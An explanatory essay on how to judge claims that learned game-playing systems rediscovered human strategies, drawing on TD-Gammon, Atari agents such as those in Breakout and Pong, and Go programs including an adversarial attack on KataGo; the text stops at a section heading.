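# What it shows when a learned system rediscovers a known human strategy

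## What a claim of rediscovery says, and what would support it

Machine-learning systems sometimes arrive at a strategy, algorithm or scientific law that people already had, which is usually called "rediscovery". For example, Go programs trained without human games have played corner sequences that professionals knew well, and equation-finding programs have found Kepler's third law from data on the planets' distances and periods. Here, a "known strategy" means a rule, heuristic, algorithm or law that people had stated before the system produced it. To claim rediscovery is to say that a learned system arrived at a known strategy without anyone giving it that strategy. The match is evidence for different things depending on what the person making the claim means.

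In backgammon, a checker standing alone is called a "blot". An opponent who lands on it "hits" it and sends it back to the far end of the board. Two or more checkers together make a "point", where the opponent cannot land. Beginners soon learn to hit, to leave few blots, and to build points. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reported that neural networks picked up these tactics within a few thousand games, given only the positions of the checkers and the results of their own games.

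The claim that such a network rediscovered the beginner's tactics can mean four things. It can mean only that the network's moves match the ones the tactics recommend in the positions someone checked. It can mean that the network follows the same rule as the human player, so that the rule explains the moves. It can mean that the network learned the tactics without being given human games, hints or ready-made concepts. And it can mean that the match shows that these are good backgammon tactics, or that the game pushes any competent learner towards them.

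Tesauro's analysis shows why matching moves do not establish the rest of the claim. Tesauro found that a linear function of the raw inputs could express all of these early concepts. Such a function subtracts a fixed amount for a blot and adds a fixed amount for a point, whatever else is on the board. A strong player values each feature according to the rest of the position. The 7 point, for example, is valuable early in the game because it blocks the opponent and gives one's own checkers a place to land, but it is a liability once all the other checkers are home. The networks learned to take such context into account only later in training. A network with a fixed value for the 7 point and one that had learned the exception could choose the same moves for much of a game and different moves towards the end.

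The match is also weaker evidence about backgammon than it looks. Tesauro points out that multilayer networks often extract the linear part of a problem first in many applications. "Blots are bad" may therefore have appeared early partly because of how such networks learn, as well as because of the game.

### Learning by self-play

Tesauro's program, TD-Gammon, used reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a single number that indicates how good the outcome was. Training changes the agent's policy, its mapping from situations to actions, to increase the reward. The reward often comes late. In backgammon it comes at the end of the game, and the learner has to estimate how much each of dozens of moves contributed to the result.

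TD-Gammon handled the delay between a move and the game's result by using a network to forecast the result from each position. After every move, the training rule adjusted the network's weights to bring the forecast for the previous position closer to the forecast for the new one, with progressively smaller corrections for earlier positions. After the last move, the actual result replaced the next forecast. To choose a move, the program scored every legal move and played the one with the best forecast. Neither the training rule nor the method of choosing moves refers to human moves.

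The network learned through self-play, training on games in which it chose the moves for both sides. It started from random weights, and its first games could last several hundred or even several thousand moves, while human games take 50 or 60.

Self-play also determines the agent's training distribution, which is the set of situations it meets in training and how often it meets them. Situations that are rare or absent in training are off-distribution. In backgammon, the dice lead to a wide range of positions. Tesauro warned that in games without chance, a self-taught program may explore only a narrow part of the game and settle on a terrible strategy that looks sound because the copy it plays against never exploits its flaws. Researchers had already found failures of this sort in checkers and Go. So even if a program agrees with human experts on every position that its own games produce,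 it may not agree with them on others.

The automatic discovery of useful features had been a goal of game-learning research since Arthur Samuel's checkers program. TD-Gammon was an early success, and it also shows how easily the four claims are confused. After 200,000 games, the best network with raw-board input reached a strong intermediate level, about equal to that of Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from a database of expert games. From version 1.0 on, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features, which encoded concepts that experts considered important, so "unaided" describes the raw-board networks much better than the versions that played world champions. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. The program disagreed with the experts on how to play opening rolls of 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. For thirty years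 nearly all of them had "slotted", moving a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point at a high risk of a hit. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon played out the alternatives many times with different dice and rated slotting below "splitting" the two back checkers. A few top players tried the split and did well with it, and by 1995 slotting had almost vanished from tournaments. The tournament results were a more independent check than the analysis, because TD-Gammon had both preferred the split and played out the alternatives. If the program had agreed with the experts on these rolls, many people would have taken the agreement as confirmation of what now looks like a mistake.

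### Same answers, different steps

The difference between matching someone's behaviour and following the same rule was familiar long before TD-Gammon. The philosopher Jerry Fodor drew it in *Psychological Explanation* (1968), and Rosenberg and Mackintosh discussed it in *On Fodor's Distinction Between Strong and Weak Equivalence in Machine Simulation* (1973). The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made it central to the question of when a computer program explains a human ability. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs over some stated range, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. Dawson's textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* illustrates a merely weak match with ELIZA, a 1960s conversation program that persuaded some people they were talking to a human. It fitted their sentences into templates, and its programmer never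 meant it to understand them.

Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses a cleaner example, which comes from Owen Flanagan. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, and 126 for the input 6. One procedure that does this computes

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n.

A second procedure computes the same product and then adds (2n − n). Both procedures give the same output for every n, but the second doubles n and then subtracts n, so it passes through states that the first never produces. Buller's definition of strong equivalence excludes this pair because it requires each intermediate state of one procedure to correspond to exactly one state of the other, and the transitions to correspond as well.

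Weak equivalence depends on the range of inputs being compared. In the same example, the product is zero for inputs from 1 to 5, so a third machine that returns its input unchanged is weakly equivalent to both procedures over that range, but it is wrong by 120 when the input is 6.

The cause of a match may even lie outside the system. In *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), Pylyshyn imagines a box that emits electrical blips. A double blip nearly always comes before a single one, except after one longer pattern, where the order is reversed. The box is sending English words in Morse code, and the regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sends German or French instead, the regularity disappears, although the wiring is the same. Pylyshyn concludes that long observation of the box in its usual surroundings had revealed almost nothing about how it works. Switching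 the language is an intervention, a deliberate change to the situation or to the system's internals to see what the behaviour depends on.

Psychologists and philosophers disputed for years whether any evidence could establish strong equivalence. Pylyshyn thought that indirect evidence could, such as the time a task takes, the errors people make and the partial results they pass through. The standard illustration is an experiment by Saul Sternberg (1966). People memorised a short list, saw a single item and said whether it had been on the list. A search that stops when it finds the item and a search that always runs to the end give the same answers, but their timing should differ. If the search stops early, each extra item should add about half as much time to a "yes" as to a "no", since a successful search covers only half the list on average. Sternberg found that the added time was the same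 for both, which suggests that people search to the end. Pylyshyn concedes that the full picture is more complicated and that disagreement persists.

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, took the opposite view. The question was whether the mind stores images in something like pictures or in abstract propositions. Anderson argued that no one can evaluate a claim about a representation without specifying the processes that operate on it, and that very different representations yield identical predictions about behaviour when combined with suitable processes. Anderson concluded that the question would stay open "barring decisive physiological data". Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support this conclusion, and that a difference in representation can make a qualitative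 difference to performance.

Buller's objection is narrower and harder to answer. Suppose one theory implies that problem A takes more steps than problem B, a second theory implies that B takes more, and people are slower on A. A defender of the second theory can reply that the steps for B run on faster neurons. Timing can decide between the theories only if each comes with an account of how the brain carries out its steps. Buller argues that errors don't help either, because rival theories that reproduce all of a person's outputs also reproduce the mistakes. Pylyshyn (1978) had admitted part of this in *Computational models and empirical constraints*, calling such experimental methods relatively weak compared with broader demands, such as that a model be able to do the task at all and extend to new ones.

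This problem is easier to address in trained networks than in brains. Researchers can record every internal state of a network, change any of them, and observe the effect. They therefore have the counterpart of Anderson's missing physiological data, though even with full access, more than one procedure may fit the evidence. When an experimenter has only the moves, prices or text, Anderson and Buller's worries still largely apply.

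### What an agreement is worth

Buller assumes that data are evidence in a choice between theories only if they give grounds for preferring one theory to another. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over a rival. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. The odds after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

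Suppose a system's moves look like those of a known strategy, and the system follows either that strategy's rule or a rival rule that usually recommends the same move. If the two seem equally likely at the start, the prior odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that on ordinary positions a system following the known rule would agree with the strategy 99% of the time, and one following the rival 97% of the time. Each agreement then multiplies the odds in favor of the known rule by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. Twenty independent agreements in a row multiply them by about 1.5, which raises the probability of the known rule from 50% to only about 60%. The increase is small because a system following the rival would also have a better than even chance of agreeing all twenty times.

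If the rival predicts agreement only 10% of the time in a particular position, and the system agrees with the known strategy there, the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.10, or 9.9. That raises the probability of the rule from 50% to about 91%, as much as some 113 agreements on ordinary positions would. A disagreement there would cut the probability from 50% to about 1%, whereas a disagreement on an ordinary position would cut it to 25%. Such a position is a diagnostic case, a situation in which the known strategy and its rivals predict different behaviour. The input 6 is a diagnostic case for Flanagan's computer, and so is a late backgammon position for a network that may have learned when the 7 point stops being useful.

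The result depends on the inputs, and the rival's 97% is usually the least certain of them. One way to estimate it is to build a null model, a system without the strategy, and measure how often it passes the same test. The twenty agreements also have to be independent, which is unlikely if all twenty positions come from one game. The rule itself must stay fixed. Pylyshyn, in *Computation and cognition* (1980), warned that theorists can adjust a computational model after the fact to fit almost any set of observations, and the 99% no longer holds if someone rewords the known strategy after each mismatch. Diagnostic cases are often off-distribution, so a system that follows the rule on familiar positions may misread them. If the rule predicts agreement there only 60% of the time, the same success yields a probability of about 86%, and a failure is much weaker evidence against the rule.

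All of this concerns whether the system follows the rule. To judge whether the strategy is good, we need to ask how often a learner of this type would have adopted it even if it were poor. Self-play within a narrow range of positions can make that probability uncomfortably high.

Closer agreement with the human strategy does almost nothing to show that the system found it unaided. The rival explanation is contamination, meaning that what the system was trained on or given included the answer or strong hints of it. A system that copied the strategy would match it just as a system that worked it out would, so the likelihood ratio of even a perfect match is close to 1. A record of what the system received can distinguish the two explanations. Sometimes a shared detail that the task does not explain can also distinguish them, such as a mistake that appears in both the published strategy and the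 system's version.

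## Atari: the Breakout tunnel and the Pong rally

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. A brick disappears when the ball hits it, and the player loses a life by missing the ball. Skilled players dig a tunnel by sending the ball at one part of the wall until they have cleared a whole column. The ball then passes through the gap and bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall, quickly removing many bricks. The top bricks are worth the most points, and the player cannot miss the ball while it is up there.

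In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. Their deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network, learned to play many Atari games from the screen image and the score, and they suggested that it had learned to tunnel in Breakout. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *TOYBOX*, described this suggestion as speculation. In a later paper on the same software, also titled *TOYBOX*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) wrote that tunneling was perhaps the most written-about high-level strategy in the field.

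Agents that dig tunnels in ordinary games may follow different rules. One might aim wherever a gap in the wall is nearly open. Another might send the ball to the same place in every game and open a tunnel there as a by-product. Agents may also tunnel for different reasons than people do. Foley and colleagues note that Atari agents typically receive a reward of 1 whenever the score rises, however many points the brick was worth. The extra value of the top bricks then makes no difference to the agent, but a tunnel still helps because the rewards arrive faster.

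### Saliency maps and the "tunneling mode"

A saliency map is a heat map, laid over an input image, of how strongly each region affects a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made theirs by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time. If I is the current frame and I′ is the same frame with a blur centred on some point, the saliency of that point is

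½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

where π is the list of scores that the network gives to the possible actions. A large value means that blurring the detail around that point changes the scores a lot. Their agents also had a second output, the "critic", which forecast future reward, and they made a separate map for it in the same way.

Greydanus and colleagues' Breakout agent seemed to enter and leave a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. They had expected the places where a tunnel was possible to become salient early in the game and stay salient. In their example, the critic's saliency map shows little activity at first, but 20 frames later the far left of the wall is bright, and it stays bright for the next 70 frames.

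The critic predicts reward but does not move the paddle. During training, the map for the agent's actions came to centre on the ball and the paddle. An agent that sends the ball to the left out of habit would also learn to predict more reward once the left of the wall is thin, since a burst of points usually follows. We would therefore expect the same critic's map whether or not the agent was acting out of habit.

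Saliency maps can still show what a network relies on. Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on screens with an extra row of pixels that revealed an expert's next move, and others on screens where those pixels were random. They could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly showed which agents depended on the hints. They knew what to look for in that experiment, whereas in Breakout they had to guess what a bright patch on the map meant.

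In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had more direct experimental support. They then tested the claim that the map is bright around a tunnel because the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If that were true, the bright region should move when the tunnel does. They took a frame with a bright tunnel and reflected the bricks from left to right, first on their own and then together with the ball and the paddle. In both cases, the brightness did not move with the tunnel. When they slid the bricks sideways instead, the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. They concluded that the brightness depended heavily on the location, so a tunnel that formed there could look like the cause.

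This result makes a bright patch over a tunnel on a saliency map poor evidence that an agent aims at tunnels. The experiment does not show where the agent aims, because Atrey and colleagues measured the maps and not the path of the ball. They also found that an agent's behaviour can change without a matching change in its saliency map. When they altered the score displayed in the maze game Amidar, the agent's performance fell by different amounts depending on the alteration, but the saliency of the score followed a similar pattern each time. An agent might therefore still aim at a tunnel that had been moved, even if its map looked different.

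### Boards with one brick left

Testing the agent's aim requires boards that ordinary play rarely produces, and the standard Atari emulator offers no practical way to make them. Foley, Tosch and colleagues therefore rewrote Breakout and two other games as Toybox, which lets a researcher pause a game, change its state and have the agent resume play. For the tunnel test, they removed all but one brick from a single column and counted the time steps until the agent hit the remaining brick. They repeated this for every brick in the wall. An agent that looks for nearly finished tunnels should hit the remaining brick quickly wherever it is.

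The agent that Tosch and colleagues tested did so in only one column, near the centre. It was a little slower in the column to the left and for some bricks at the upper left, and it took about equally long for all the others. Median times ranged from 17 to 400 steps. When the researchers watched the games, they saw the ball go to predictable places whatever the board looked like.

A nearly finished tunnel away from the agent's favourite column tests whether the agent responds to the state of the wall or follows a fixed habit. An agent that responds to the wall should finish the tunnel quickly. This agent was slow to do so, as expected if it was following a fixed habit.

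Tosch and colleagues report this test for a single agent, which they trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly. Foley and colleagues had run the same test on two PPO agents. The one trained for 10 million steps favoured the right side of the screen, and the one trained for 50 million steps favoured the centre column. The second agent may be the one Tosch and colleagues tested, which was also trained for 50 million steps. It averaged 777 points out of a possible 864, so an agent can come close to a perfect score while being good at only one tunnel.

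These agents do not seem to have had trouble with unfamiliar boards in general. Foley and colleagues also launched the ball at angles the agents may never have seen in training, and the agents handled most of them. The exceptions were horizontal launches, where the ball never comes down, and some vertical ones, where the better agent kept hitting the ball straight up and made no progress.

Poor aim is a more serious alternative explanation. When Foley and colleagues left just one brick on the board, both agents took a long time to hit it in many positions. An agent that cannot place the ball accurately will be slow to finish a tunnel even if its policy responds to the gap. The predictable shots count against this explanation, but the researchers judged predictability by eye and did not measure it. Neither paper reports how people do on the same boards. A person with a favourite side might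 also be slower on the other, though probably not twenty times slower.

The tests also used different kinds of agent from Mnih and colleagues' DQN, which estimates the value of each action and learns repeatedly from a store of past experience. Atrey and colleagues used A2C, which, like PPO, adjusts the policy directly from recent play. This difference may matter in Breakout. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency of each type of object over many frames. By the end of training, the bricks accounted for about 60% of the total in DQN agents and about 20% in PPO and A2C agents. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN agents' scores collapsed, while those of the PPO and A2C agents barely changed.

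A DQN agent might therefore respond to a moved tunnel where a PPO agent would not. It might also depend on the bricks for a reason unrelated to tunnels. Trained agents do open tunnels in ordinary play without being told to. For the PPO agents in Toybox, the best explanation is a habit of sending the ball to one place. These tests don't settle whether the same explanation holds for DQN, the agent that made the tunnel famous.

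### Pong without watching the ball

In Pong, two players bat a ball back and forth, and each scores a point when the ball gets past the other's paddle. The first to 21 wins. The obvious human strategy is to watch the ball and move the paddle to meet it. Trained agents easily beat the game's built-in opponent, which suggested that they had learned this strategy too.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that their Pong agent relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. To keep its policy readable, the agent chooses moves with a decision tree, a sequence of simple yes-or-no tests on the positions of the objects and the distances between them.

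This works because the built-in opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded 100,000 frames of a game against a random player and found a correlation of 0.996 between the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle. The two heights must roughly match when the opponent returns the ball, and the paddle keeps following the ball as it travels back towards the agent. An agent that moves level with the opponent's paddle therefore makes almost the same moves as one that moves level with the ball, and earns almost the same reward during training. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide. The correlation could be weaker when a skilled agent plays, since such an agent wins by placing the ball where the opponent arrives late.

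Delfosse and colleagues tested whether other agents used the same shortcut by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing as before. A person who watches the ball would hardly be affected. The readable agents dropped to the level of random play, and so did ordinary deep networks trained with PPO, which could no longer return the ball. DQN agents suffered similar drops. Saliency maps had not revealed the shortcut, because they had marked the ball and both paddles as important.

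Hiding an object also makes the screen look unlike anything in training, and that alone could disrupt a network's play. Delfosse and colleagues therefore also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. The screen looks normal, but the opponent's position no longer shows where the ball is. They also trained readable agents without giving them the opponent's position. These agents scored as well as the others in normal Pong and could still play when the opponent was invisible. An agent can therefore learn to play from the ball, but ordinary training does little to make it do so.

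Greydanus and colleagues had noticed several years earlier that a Pong agent seemed to ignore the ball, and they explained it differently. Their agent won more than 95% of its games, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not reach. As the ball approached, blurring it had little effect on the agent's action scores, and only blurring the agent's own paddle had much effect. They pointed out that the ball and the opponent move deterministically, and concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that reliably won the point, so it hardly needed to track the ball from frame to frame.

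If the opponent is made invisible, an agent that learned a series of actions should still play well, because the ball moves as before, whereas an agent that follows the opponent's paddle should fail. The agents that Delfosse and colleagues tested failed, but this does not show that Greydanus and colleagues were wrong about theirs. Delfosse and colleagues used a version of the game that randomly repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, which would soon disrupt a memorised series. And if Greydanus and colleagues' agent had been following the opponent's paddle, that paddle should have been bright on its map.

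A third explanation is that the agent was tracking the ball all along, but the blurring test didn't detect it. Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the current frame, and the agent had a memory that carried information from one frame to the next. If that memory already held the ball's earlier position and its speed, blurring the ball for one frame would change little. In a preliminary test, the researchers found that the agent's memory affected its choices most just before the ball reached the paddle.

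### Easier games for people and agents

An agent may fail in a changed game simply because the game has become harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by changing games in ways that should make them easier, or at least no harder, for people. Their software, HackAtari, overwrites values in the emulated game's memory and offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. They tested six kinds of deep agent, all trained only on the original games, on up to 17 games with one to four variations of each.

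The researchers also recruited about 130 people online, at least eight for each of 15 games. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes with scores recorded, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. People did better on the variation than on the original in 13 of the 15 games, including Pong, where the opponent stops moving. They did slightly worse at Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse at Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. The deep agents' scores fell in most of the same variations. IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of a game at once, was the most robust of the six agents, but it still lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

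The table gives some of the scores Blüml and colleagues report, before and after the change. Each score is an average over the middle half of the results.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after its return | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all the cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
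| Breakout: red ball and paddle | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: red bricks | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |

The strangest result is from Freeway, a game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. When the traffic was stopped, the PPO agent lost about three quarters of its score, even though the player had almost nothing left to do.

Kangaroo is harder to interpret. The player controls a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues found that agents score more by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. Without the monkeys, an agent that has learned to punch them has no way to score. It had learned what the game rewarded, so its failure is a different kind of problem from the shortcut in Pong.

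The Breakout changes affect only colours, so they cannot show whether an agent aims at tunnels. An agent can fail under them because it no longer recognises the ball or the paddle, whatever strategy it had learned. Beylier and colleagues found that their DQN agents' performance collapsed when the bricks changed colour, but the DQN agents in HackAtari did slightly better with red bricks. The two studies used different agents, and perhaps different colours, so the dependence on brick colour may not be a general feature of DQN.

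The comparison with people also has a weakness, because the participants were still learning as they played, whereas the agents could not learn during the test. The participants also always played the variation last. They improved even on several variations that do not obviously make the game easier, such as the red ball and paddle in Breakout, which suggests that practice explains part of the gain. The study still provides good evidence that most of the changes did not make the games harder, and the argument about shortcuts depends on that.

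Beating Pong's built-in opponent is very weak evidence that an agent has learned to watch the ball. When the opponent stopped moving after its return, the PPO agents went from winning by about 21 points to 3 (a score of 18) to losing by about 6 to 21 (a score of −15). Blüml and colleagues measure the change as a share of the agent's original margin over random play. If random play scores about −21 in both versions, the agents lost about 85% of that margin.

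IMPALA lost only about 10% of its margin, which is within the uncertainty of the scores. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its training method may explain its robustness, but they did not test this. IMPALA was also the weakest of the three in ordinary Pong, so the DQN and PPO agents would have seemed more likely to have learned the human strategy if judged by those scores alone.

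## Go: corner sequences, ladders and encircled groups

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. The stones never move. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its "liberties". A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. At the end, each player counts the points they occupy or surround, and White gets a bonus for moving second. A group is "alive" if the opponent can no longer capture it and "dead" if its owner can no longer save it.

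Players usually make their first moves in the corners, where surrounding territory takes the fewest stones. Over time they have settled on standard corner sequences, called "joseki", which usually give both sides a fair result.

### Joseki without human games

In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go entirely by self-play. Its network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result. Before each move, a search guided by the network explores 1,600 continuations. How often the search tries each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which usually favours stronger moves than the network does alone. If z is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, training adjusts the network to reduce

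(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term is the error of the forecast. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those of the search. Human moves appear nowhere in the formula.

The program began with random moves and played 4.9 million games in three days. After three hours it played like a beginner, with both sides greedily capturing stones. Silver and colleagues picked out five human joseki that came up during training, labelled "small avalanche", "knight's move pincer", "attach and draw back", "5-3 point press" and "pincer 3-3 point". They dated each one by its first appearance in self-play. This is a lenient test, because the program chose the first 30 moves of every training game at random in proportion to π, with some noise added to the search. Over millions of games, any reasonable player choosing moves this way might play a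 few known sequences without preferring them.

The sequence that the program played most often at each stage is better evidence. At 10 hours of training, it was a weak corner move. At 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play often and in which a player enters the opponent's corner on the point three lines in from both edges. Later in training, the program switched to a new variation. If Silver and colleagues had stopped training at 47 hours, the program's most frequent corner sequence would have been one that professionals also play.

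Contamination is unlikely here. Silver and colleagues list what they built in: the rules and scoring, the grid shape of the board, and that rotating or reflecting a position, or swapping the colours, changes nothing important. They left out a rule that all earlier programs had, against filling the protected empty points that keep one's own groups alive. None of the built-in knowledge includes a corner sequence, so the system's joseki are strong evidence that a learner can reach them independently.

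The corner sequences are much weaker evidence about the rule the program follows. A person may play a joseki from memory, or because the exchange seems fair. AlphaGo Zero plays whatever its search of the whole board favours, and either process can produce the same ten moves. A corner where a distant stone makes the standard moves bad, or where the opponent departs from them, would help tell the two apart. Silver and colleagues report how often the sequences occurred, but frequency doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

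Agreement with professionals is also a poor guide to how well a program plays. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network gave its highest probability to the professional's move in 49% of positions, against 54% for a network of the same design trained on human games. Yet the self-taught program had beaten the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) rebuilt DeepMind's method as open-source software. Less than a tenth of the way through training, their network's agreement with professionals levelled off at about 46%, but its play kept improving.

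### Ladders

A ladder is one of the first tactics Go players learn. The attacker leaves a group with a single liberty. The defender adds a stone to gain a second liberty, the attacker fills one of the two, and the same situation recurs one point further along a diagonal. If the chase reaches the edge of the board, the defender loses the group. If it runs into one of the defender's own stones, called a "ladder breaker", the group escapes and the attacker's position usually collapses.

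Beginners understand ladders after a few examples, because each step repeats the one before and they can follow the diagonal to see what lies at the end. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in training, after far subtler concepts.

The program's design suggests why. Its network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighbouring points, while a ladder can depend on a stone on the far side of the board. The search could in principle read a ladder to the end, since each step leaves hardly any choice of moves, but it mostly explores moves the network already rates highly. If the network gives the next move of a ladder a low rating, the search will tend to explore other moves instead.

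Tian and colleagues tested this weakness using 100 games with ladders that an early version of their program had played on a public server. That version had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. They extracted the decisive position from each ladder game and gave these positions to the main network at different stages of its training. Its ladder play improved unevenly, and got worse for a while each time they reduced the size of the training adjustments. It was still making mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 continuations per move reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

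Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are badly suited to ladders and memorise particular situations instead of learning a general rule. The benefit of extra search fits this suspicion, because a network that had learned such a rule should have needed less help from a search that plays the moves out.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) examined how a network handles ladders without search. The network was from Leela Zero, an open-source program that copies AlphaGo Zero's design almost exactly. Du made 50 pairs of boards showing the start of a ladder, with a breaker on one board in each pair. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the probability that the network gave to continuing the ladder was 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. So the network can tell simple ladders that work from ones that don't.

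To find out how, Du ran the network on a board without a breaker while replacing some of the network's internal values with those from the matching board with a breaker. Each layer of the network has 256 "channels", which are grids of numbers laid out like the board. Replacing channel 118 alone in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the breaker's full effect on the log probability, enough to cut the probability from 39.7% to about 6%. The next most important channel produced only 15.7% of the effect.

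Channel 118 does not detect ladders. When Du moved one stone so that the board no longer had a ladder, the network's preferred moves changed completely, but the channel stayed nearly the same. It works for ladders running in one of the four diagonal directions, and a similar channel seems to exist for each of the others, whereas a human player has one rule for all four.

Du also found channels that seemed to play the ladder out step by step, but these had no causal effect on the decision. The network's judgement forms about as early as information from the breaker can reach the relevant point. Du concluded that the network uses simple heuristics and does not search internally. The heuristics must have limits, because information travels at most two points per layer. Five layers cover about ten points, so the network would need some later mechanism to account for a breaker on the far side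 of the board.

Experienced players can also judge a simple ladder by glancing along the diagonal, and can check by reading out the moves, as the complete program does with its search. On simple ladders, the network is therefore weakly equivalent to a person who reads them, and Du's experiments are good evidence that it uses a different procedure. Many other programs can't be used to test whether a learned system rediscovers ladders. Du notes that several, including the original AlphaGo and the open-source program KataGo, get the outcome of ladders from separate code that people wrote.

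### The ring that KataGo misjudges

A group without liberties is removed from the board, a rule even more basic than ladders. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes positions where KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, had not mastered what follows from this rule, even though it could beat professionals.

A second program, the adversary, was trained only to beat KataGo. It learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

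In a typical game, KataGo played Black and estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary, playing White, started a small, dead-looking group in one quarter of the board. KataGo took over the area around it. From move 74, the adversary used the "dead" stones to draw KataGo's surrounding stones into a closed ring while slowly enclosing the ring from outside, trapping it between two sets of white stones. KataGo could still have saved the ring with a simple move, which Wang and colleagues think even someone who had played for a few months might find. It played elsewhere, and after White's move 189 it could no longer save the ring and lost the game.

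For most of such a game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture. More search reduced the problem but did not solve it. Search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before a move. The adversary used 600 visits throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
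|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. They took five decisive positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits, but it still chose a losing move in all five. Against other opponents, the adversary loses even to amateurs, and it earned a novice's rank in more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server.

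A person can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of Wang's co-authors, learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 against the strongest program then available on the same server. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, the attack captured the ring even in Pelrine's one loss, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. The weakness therefore extends beyond KataGo and beyond one exact sequence of moves. Scientific American quotes David Wu, who created KataGo, as saying that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

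To isolate the cause, Wang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical positions, one with the ring closed and one with it broken, by changing the colour of one or two stones or moving one stone to an adjacent point. These changes did not affect the liberties, the safety of the groups or the best moves. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently, which is strong evidence that the ring causes the error.

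A few channels in layer 26 of the network had sharply different values for the closed and the broken ring, and earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same channels showed no such difference in a control where the ring was already broken and moving a stone made no difference to it. They also changed in a later version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions. Wang and colleagues, unlike Du, did not replace the channels' values to see whether the decision changed, so the channels may reflect an error that arises earlier in the network.

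Wu hypothesises that the network evaluates a group by passing information along it from stone to stone. On a ring, the information would come back to where it started, and the network would count the same liberties again. It might then treat a ring with four liberties as if it had eight or twelve, and rate it as very safe. The same procedure gives the right answer on a group without a loop. Large rings are very rare in normal play, so self-play would seldom have penalised the mistake. However, KataGo receives some information about liberties from hand-written code. If Wu is right, the network's own estimate of the group's safety must outweigh that information.

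### Three attempts at a defence

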